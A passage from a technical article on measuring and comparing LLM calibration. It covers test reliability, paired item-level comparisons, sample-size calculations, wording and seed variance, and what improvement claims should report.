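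Frontier models are also harder to measure individually. Claude Opus 4.6 made 74 errors on the 1,500 questions, while Gemma 3 1B made 917. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a similar effect for accuracy, using a formula for the reliability of a test among models of a given ability $\theta$:

$$\rho(\theta) = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma^2_\theta \sum_j P_j(1-P_j)}$$

$P_j$ is the chance that a model of a given ability answers item $j$ correctly, and $\sigma^2_\theta$ is the variance of ability across all models, measured in log-odds. If that variance is 1, a test of 200 items has a reliability of 0.94 for models with a 90% chance on every item, but only about 0.5 for models with a 99% chance, because items that a model is almost certain to get right provide little information about its ability.

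A designer should use the spread of the models people want to compare. For a leaderboard of current frontier models, the pilot should use frontier models and leave out small, weak ones, which would raise the coefficient.

### Split-half and retest reliability in people

Psychologists score people on the same ability, usually by showing them hundreds of simple images, asking for a judgement about each, and recording their confidence. Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures of this ability in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*. They include AUROC and the M-ratio, which measures metacognitive efficiency, or discrimination relative to performance on the task. Another is the confidence difference, which is mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong.

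Rahnev measured split-half reliability by correlating scores from odd and even trials in three large datasets, and retest reliability with data from 70 people who judged on six different days whether a grid contained more Xs or Os.

| Trials per score | Split-half, average of 17 measures | Retest, M-ratio | Retest, confidence difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
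| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The trial numbers are per half, so 0.86 already applies to a test of 100 trials and needs no Spearman-Brown correction. The confidence difference had the best retest reliability of the 17 measures. Twelve of them, including the M-ratio, stayed below 0.5 even with 400 trials.

The two kinds of reliability can differ this much because day-to-day changes lower retest reliability but not split-half reliability. If someone is tired or uses the confidence scale unusually on Tuesday, this affects both halves of Tuesday's trials similarly, so split-half reliability treats the effect as a real difference between people. The effect may be gone on Thursday, and retest reliability treats it as error. More trials on Tuesday would measure ability on that day more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether the day was typical.

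An earlier study, *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021), found lower reliability even for split halves. It analysed the Confidence Database, a public collection that then held 145 studies. The M-ratio's reliability was 0.6 or lower with fewer than 400 trials, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and about 0.85 with 600 to 800. Guggenmos concluded that many studies use too few trials and recommended at least 400. Guggenmos calls this test-retest reliability, but the analysis of the real data compared alternate trials from the same experiment, so it is a form of split-half reliability.

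Rahnev attributes the lower figures to the choice of data. Many studies in the database mix several conditions, while the three datasets behind the 0.86 figure could be analyzed one condition at a time. Reliability also depends on how much the people in a study differ from one another, just as it depends on how much language models differ. The two papers' practical advice is similar, since Rahnev also recommends at least 400 trials for research on differences between people.

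People's average confidence is much more stable than their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, 120 volunteers played a 40-trial game 15 times over eight weeks, and the retest reliability of their average confidence was 0.86. In Rahnev's data, the retest reliability of average confidence was also above 0.86, even with 50 trials. The number of trials needed for one confidence score is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for another.

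### What the human results mean for models

The trial numbers from human studies do not apply directly to language models. Rahnev excluded people who got more than 95% of the trials right or gave the same confidence more than 85% of the time, because their scores can be unstable. The first rule would have excluded Claude Opus 4.6 on the Atlas's questions, and many models come close to being excluded by the second. A model that gets 95% right makes five errors in 100 trials, compared with 25 for a person who gets 75% right.

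The human data also show that the Spearman-Brown formula can fail for short tests. Starting from a reliability of 0.86 at 100 trials, the formula predicts 0.93 at 200 and 0.96 at 400, close to the measured values. But it predicts 0.76 at 50 trials, where the measured average was 0.42. Designers who want to shorten a benchmark should check the shorter version on real responses instead of relying on the formula.

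A language model's scores in repeated runs can agree almost perfectly. Contreras points out that such agreement differs from human retest reliability, because memory, mood and context don't change between a model's runs. It shows that the model's output is stable under one set of conditions. Those conditions can change if a company updates a hosted model or the software around it, or if a later team uses another prompt. Two halves of one test share all of these conditions, so comparing them doesn't show how much such changes would affect the scores.

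The Atlas's retest of GLM-5 after three months is a small example. The model's answers got the same mark on 98.5% of the questions, but its overall AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759, which would have moved it from 20th to 13th among the 33 models. There were only 35 errors in the first run and 38 in the second, so a few changes in confidence could account for the rise. The split-half correlation of 0.868 does not measure changes like this. Measuring them would require retesting all the models on a later date and treating the date as another facet.

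### What the 200-question ranking supports

The full Confidence Bench results cover 15 models, with Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367. With the invented components and three runs of 200 questions, $G$ is about 0.91 for the whole list and about 0.81 without the last model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The nine best models score between 0.103 and 0.149, and their scores vary less than error alone would produce, so the estimate of $G$ for that group is zero. Picking the group by its scores makes this estimate too low, but the whole-list value of 0.91 still doesn't apply to the top of the list.

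The number of pairs the results can separate depends on the claim. The first row of the next table uses the published variation between runs, and the other two use the invented components. Each difference in the table is the smallest that reaches the usual 95% level in a single comparison, with no correction for testing 105 pairs.

| What the claim covers | Difference needed | Pairs separated, of 105 | Neighbouring pairs separated, of 14 |
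|---|---|---|---|
| These 200 questions in this wording | 0.017 | 86 | 4 |
| New questions in this wording | 0.042 | 60 | 1 |
| New questions in a new wording | 0.058 | 53 | 1 |

Only one neighbouring pair, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in last place and Claude Sonnet 4 just above it with 0.251, remains separate for new questions. The results therefore support ranking Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the worst calibrated of the 15 models on questions like these. They also support a rough division between the leading models and those near the bottom, but not a strict order within either group.

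Another check compares the spread at the top with what luck alone would produce. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports that ten tied models are expected to spread over about three standard errors. On the real leaderboards it examines, the top ten models span 0.6 to 14.3 standard errors, and on six leaderboards they span less than three. The nine best models in Confidence Bench span 0.046. With the wording fixed, the example's standard error for a ranking is 0.015, so they span about three standard errors, almost exactly the spread expected from nine tied models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview may well be the best of the nine, but luck would also put two models in the lead if all nine were tied.

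The real error could be smaller than the example assumes. Confidence Bench mixes mathematics questions that are easy for nearly all the models with questions that they can only guess at. Much of the variation between items may therefore be common to all the models and cancel out in a ranking. If the standard error were half as large, the nine models' scores would span six standard errors, and at least some of the differences would be real. ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep the questions private so that models can't be trained on them, but a table of each model's score on each numbered question would show how large the error is without revealing the questions.

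Claims about a model's absolute score are even weaker than comparisons between models, because the difficulty of the questions no longer cancels out. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.05 when generalized to new questions and wordings. With that margin, six models are clearly better than the random baseline of 0.1875, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are clearly worse. The other seven, three of which scored worse than the baseline, could be on either side of it. The difference between the leading models and people is also too small to be conclusive. The two leading models scored 0.103, and one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

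Adding questions would not remove the effect of refusals on the ranking. GPT-5 Nano refused or gave an unreadable reply in 19% of its responses, and the scoring rule treated each of these as a random guess. In many of the benchmark's refusals, models declined to reproduce text from copyrighted books. A model that consistently refuses such questions would be scored the same way on every new set of them, so its rank could be perfectly repeatable and still partly reflect its approach to copyright.

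## How many items an improvement claim needs

A claim that a new version of a model is better calibrated than the old one rests on a single difference in scores, which is often small. In Confidence Bench, for example, the Brier score fell by 0.046 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. The most efficient way to test such a claim is to give both versions the same items and compare their results item by item.

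### Comparing versions item by item

For each item, the analyst subtracts the old version's score from the new version's. The improvement is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If $X$ is the new version's score on an item and $Y$ is the old version's, the variance of the difference is:

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X, Y)$$

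The covariance is positive when both versions score badly on the same items. In the invented example, each version's item scores have a variance of 0.082. Of this, 0.022 comes from effects that both versions share (item difficulty and the fit between item and wording), which cancel when one version's scores are subtracted from the other's. Each version contributes the remaining 0.06, so the difference has a variance of 0.12. If the versions had answered different items, the variance would have been 0.164.

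Checking whether the two versions' confidence intervals overlap ignores this saving. Suppose two versions have Brier scores of 0.17 and 0.14 on 1,000 items. Each score has a margin of error of 0.018, so the intervals overlap. But the margin for the paired difference is 0.021, so the improvement of 0.03 is significant. If a developer doesn't publish item scores, a reader can still use a formula that Miller gives to calculate the paired standard error from each version's standard error and the correlation between their item scores.

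Wang shows how much pairing can achieve on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Difference in accuracy needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing removes the difficulty that the models share, and averaging removes run noise. Combining them helps much more than using either alone, because each method leaves the other source of error in place. These figures are for accuracy, and the saving for a calibration score could be larger or smaller.

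### Choosing the number of items

The differences in Wang's table are just large enough to be significant. A real improvement of exactly that size would reach significance in about half of tests, because chance would push the measured difference below the threshold as often as above it. Test designers usually aim for 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of a chosen size.

At the usual 5% level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the real difference $d$ must be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in total. Setting $d$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives:

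$$n = \frac{7.85 \times \text{Var}(X - Y)}{d^2}$$

The next table applies this to the invented example, with one run per item and both versions using the same wording. The last two columns show what happens if the versions are more alike.

| Brier improvement | Items in the example (variance 0.12) | Items if scores correlate at 0.5 (variance 0.082) | Items if only run noise differs (variance 0.04) |
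|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 380 | 260 | 130 |
| 0.02 | 2,360 | 1,610 | 790 |
| 0.01 | 9,400 | 6,400 | 3,100 |

Comparing closely related versions usually takes fewer items because they tend to do well and badly on the same ones. The item scores in the example correlate at only 0.27. Wang's rule of thumb for accuracy, that a paired difference varies about as much as a single model's score, implies a correlation of about 0.5. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

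With one run per item, run noise limits how similar two versions' scores can be. In the example, even the difference between two runs of the same model would have a variance of 0.04. Repeated runs are therefore much more useful here than when measuring a single model's level. If two versions differ in little but run noise, 200 items with four runs each are about as informative as 800 items with one run. In the main example, however, four runs per item would reduce the number of items needed to detect an improvement of 0.02 only from 2,360 to about 1,770.

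In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between models whose scores differ with a variance of 1/9 takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. For a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, Miller calculates that going from one run to ten would lower the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) had already pointed out that a small test set may detect only large improvements.

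With the example's components and three runs, the improvement of 0.046 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 2.1 standard errors, which is just significant for new questions in the same wording. But a test of 200 questions would detect a real improvement of that size only about 57% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 350 questions.

Kotawala suggests publishing this comparison as the ratio of items used to items needed, which is about 0.6 here. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that involves choosing sensible sentence endings, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The difference was significant under one standard test (p = 0.049) but not under another (p = 0.054). The ratio was about 0.5, meaning that the comparison used about half the questions needed for a difference that small.

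Using a standard sample-size calculator for a paired test can give half the number of items required. In Kotawala's example, comparing two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 takes 1,028 shared items. Three common tools or formulas return a count for each of two separate groups, and multiplying that count by 1 minus the correlation gives only 515.

In a paired test, grouped items also raise the requirement, sometimes by a lot, if the difference between the versions varies from group to group. One pair of neighbours on MMLU-Pro was 6.6 points apart, which would take 432 independent questions to detect. But much of the gap came from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621. The higher figure applies to a claim about new subjects, but not to one about the same mix of subjects.

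### The limit set by wording

These counts apply only if the claim is limited to the wording tested. The model-by-prompt variance component of 0.0002 applies to each version, so the difference measured with one wording has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0002} = 0.02$ from this source alone. An improvement that averages 0.02 over all equivalent wordings could easily appear as zero or 0.04 with the one wording the developer used. Even with unlimited items, the measured difference would have to exceed 0.039 to support a claim about all equivalent wordings.

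With five wordings, this standard deviation falls to about 0.009 and the threshold to 0.018. A real improvement of 0.02 would then be significant only about 60% of the time, however many items the test had. Detecting it 80% of the time would take at least eight wordings. About 500 items divided among five wordings are enough to establish an improvement of 0.05.

The limit may be less strict for two versions of one model. If a change of wording affects both in nearly the same way, most of the effect cancels out. A developer can check this with little extra work by calculating the improvement separately for each wording and seeing how much it varies.

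### When ECE falls but calibration does not improve

A new version of a model can show a statistically significant drop in expected calibration error (ECE) without being better calibrated. Small samples inflate ECE by an amount that depends on how the model spreads its confidences, so ECE can fall just because the new version's confidences occupy fewer bins. A paired test on the same items does not remove this effect.

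The spread of confidences affects ECE even without this inflation. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, simulated a model whose accuracy at each confidence level stayed fixed while the mix of inputs shifted. Its ECE changed considerably because the model gave more or fewer answers at the confidences where it was badly calibrated. They propose a measure that is less sensitive to this, but it also needs plenty of data. It ranked four image classifiers correctly in 70% of 1,000 random samples of 500 images each.

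ECE can also get worse while a model improves in other ways. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), a new way of calculating a classifier's probabilities raised its accuracy by 9.2 points on one dataset and improved its Brier score, but its ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.124. The 95% interval for the paired change excluded zero, and ECE rose with 10, 15 or 20 bins. The original predictions had a low ECE although only 24% of them were correct.

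### Fewer mistakes or better-judged confidence

The first section showed that higher accuracy alone can improve the Brier score of a model that gives every answer the same confidence. Yang and colleagues show that this also happens when confidence varies, as long as the average squared difference is lower for right answers than for wrong ones, as it nearly always is.

Paired data can help distinguish a model that makes fewer mistakes from one that judges its confidence better. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* took the questions that an earlier version of a model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70 out of 100. It then checked how many of them the later version got right, and how confident the later version was in its remaining wrong answers.

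| Step | Confident errors by the earlier version | Later version right | Change in confidence where still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 83% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 to V3.2 | 160 | 38% | −2.0 |

AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771 between the Gemma models and from 0.708 to 0.798 between Opus 4.1 and 4.5. Gemma's score rose mainly because the new model stopped making most of the old one's confident mistakes. Confidence in the mistakes that remained barely fell, and the new model's confidence averaged 91 on 32 questions that only the old model got right. Opus 4.5 corrected a much smaller share of the old errors, but average confidence in the remaining ones fell from 89 to 81.

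Lower confidence in remaining errors doesn't prove better judgement, because a model that became more cautious about everything would also be less confident in them. Opus 4.5 was also less confident on the old errors that it fixed. But lowering every confidence by the same amount would leave AUROC unchanged, so the large rise in AUROC suggests that the new version's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Some fall in confidence is also likely because the analysis picked questions on which the earlier version was highly confident. This effect is probably small, since there was no such fall from Opus 4.5 to 4.7.

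Most of the Brier score improvement on these questions would come from fixing errors, even for Opus 4.5, the clearest case of better judgement. Going by the average confidences, the errors that Gemma 4 fixed would improve its score by about 0.16. For Opus 4.5, the 28 or so fixed errors would improve the score by about 0.013, and lower confidence in the 52 remaining errors would improve it by only 0.005. Detecting a change of 0.005 with the example's variance would take about 38,000 items, but checking the 52 remaining errors directly gave a clear result. A developer who wants to show better judgement should therefore analyse the remaining errors as well as the overall score.

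The number of remaining errors limits this check too. The Atlas used 1,500 questions, but at each of the first three steps in the table, the later version still missed only about 40 to 55 of the questions that the earlier version had confidently answered wrong. A more accurate pair of models would leave fewer such questions.

Training can also improve the Brier score while making confidence less useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning for calibration improved the Brier score and ECE during training but lowered AUROC. A model could get these results by giving nearly every answer a confidence close to its overall accuracy, which would not help a user decide which answers to check.

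### The best of several variants

Developers often train or configure several variants and announce only the best. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the highest score. If $K$ equally good variants have independent errors, the best score will exceed their true level, on average, by the standard error times the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is about 1.5 for ten variants and 2.0 for 27.

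With 200 items and one wording, the example's standard error for comparing models is 0.017. The best-scoring of ten equally good variants would therefore appear better than it is by about 0.027 on average, and the best-scoring of 27 by about 0.035. The effect would be smaller for nearly identical variants, because they share most of their errors. If they differed only in run noise, it would be about 0.015 for ten variants.

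Selection also makes false positives more common. A variant that is no better than its predecessor has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. The chance that at least one of ten such variants appears significantly better can reach 22%, and with 27 variants it can reach about 50%.

The cleanest solution is to pick the best variant on one set of items and compare it with the predecessor on another. The second test needs no correction, so 2,360 items are enough to detect an improvement of 0.02 in the example. If there are no fresh items, the developer can use a stricter significance threshold. For ten comparisons, dividing the 5% threshold by ten raises the requirement to about 4,000 items. Kotawala calculates that 40 comparisons would slightly more than double the number of items needed.

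Comparing many versions in a table requires both pairing and this kind of correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and applies it to six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. A similar problem arises when a developer keeps adding items and stops as soon as the difference is significant, because the developer is in effect running many tests. Kotawala finds that using a threshold that stays valid under such monitoring also roughly doubles the number of items needed.

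### Claims about a training method

Many papers claim that a method improves calibration, which is broader than a claim about one trained model. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), for instance, adds a Brier score to the reward for correct answers during reinforcement learning, and reports better calibration with little loss of accuracy. Retraining the same model with a different random seed changes details such as the order of the training data, which can make the result better or worse calibrated. A claim about the method therefore has to hold on average over runs with different seeds.

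More test items do not average out this variation because, as Wang points out, a training seed can affect the answers to many questions at once, unlike the randomness in a single response. When Wang compared models that differed only in training seed, he found more significant differences than chance would explain on one benchmark and fewer on another. A paired test can therefore correctly find that one checkpoint is better than another even when both came from the same method.

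*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to recognise what they know and measured AUROC on trivia questions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a mean AUROC of 0.627 over three training runs, and a more elaborate method gave 0.777 over four. The standard deviations between runs were 0.008 and 0.009, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But detecting an improvement of only 0.01 with 80% power would take about 11 training runs of each method, even with unlimited questions.

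*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) repeated its calibration training three times on each of four models. The standard deviation of ECE was at most 0.002 for two of them and larger for Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. Average ECE still fell substantially for those two, from 0.178 to 0.110 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.335 to 0.149 for Mistral 7B. With only three runs per model, these standard deviations are very uncertain.

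*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its researchers had been comparing training recipes by running each one once. When they repeated a recipe and changed only the seed, the variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar. They concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their test to measure.

The relevant sample size is then the number of independent training runs rather than the number of items. The same problem arose in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), where models made 27 independent attempts to rewrite the software around them. The smallest average change the study could detect was about 6.5 points. Testing each result an unlimited number of times would have lowered this to about 5.9 points under one assumption about run noise and to 2.1 under another. A few repeat tests are worth running first to find out whether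 to spend money on more tests or more attempts.

The comparison also needs a fair baseline. *CALIBER* (2026) started all its calibration methods from the same checkpoint, already trained to state confidence in the right format. It also included a baseline rewarded for correct answers but not for calibration. Without such controls, a method could get credit for teaching the model to follow the format or to answer more questions correctly.

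### What a claim should report

Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. A claim of better calibration is much easier to check if it comes with:

- the paired difference and its 95% interval, with the number of items and of any groups they form
- the smallest improvement that the test had an 80% chance of detecting
- accuracy, the overconfidence gap and AUROC for both versions, alongside the Brier score or ECE
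- the confidence in errors that both versions make, and how many such errors there are
- the number of wordings and runs, and the improvement under each wording
- the number of variants tried, and whether the winner was retested on new items
- for a training method, the result of every training run
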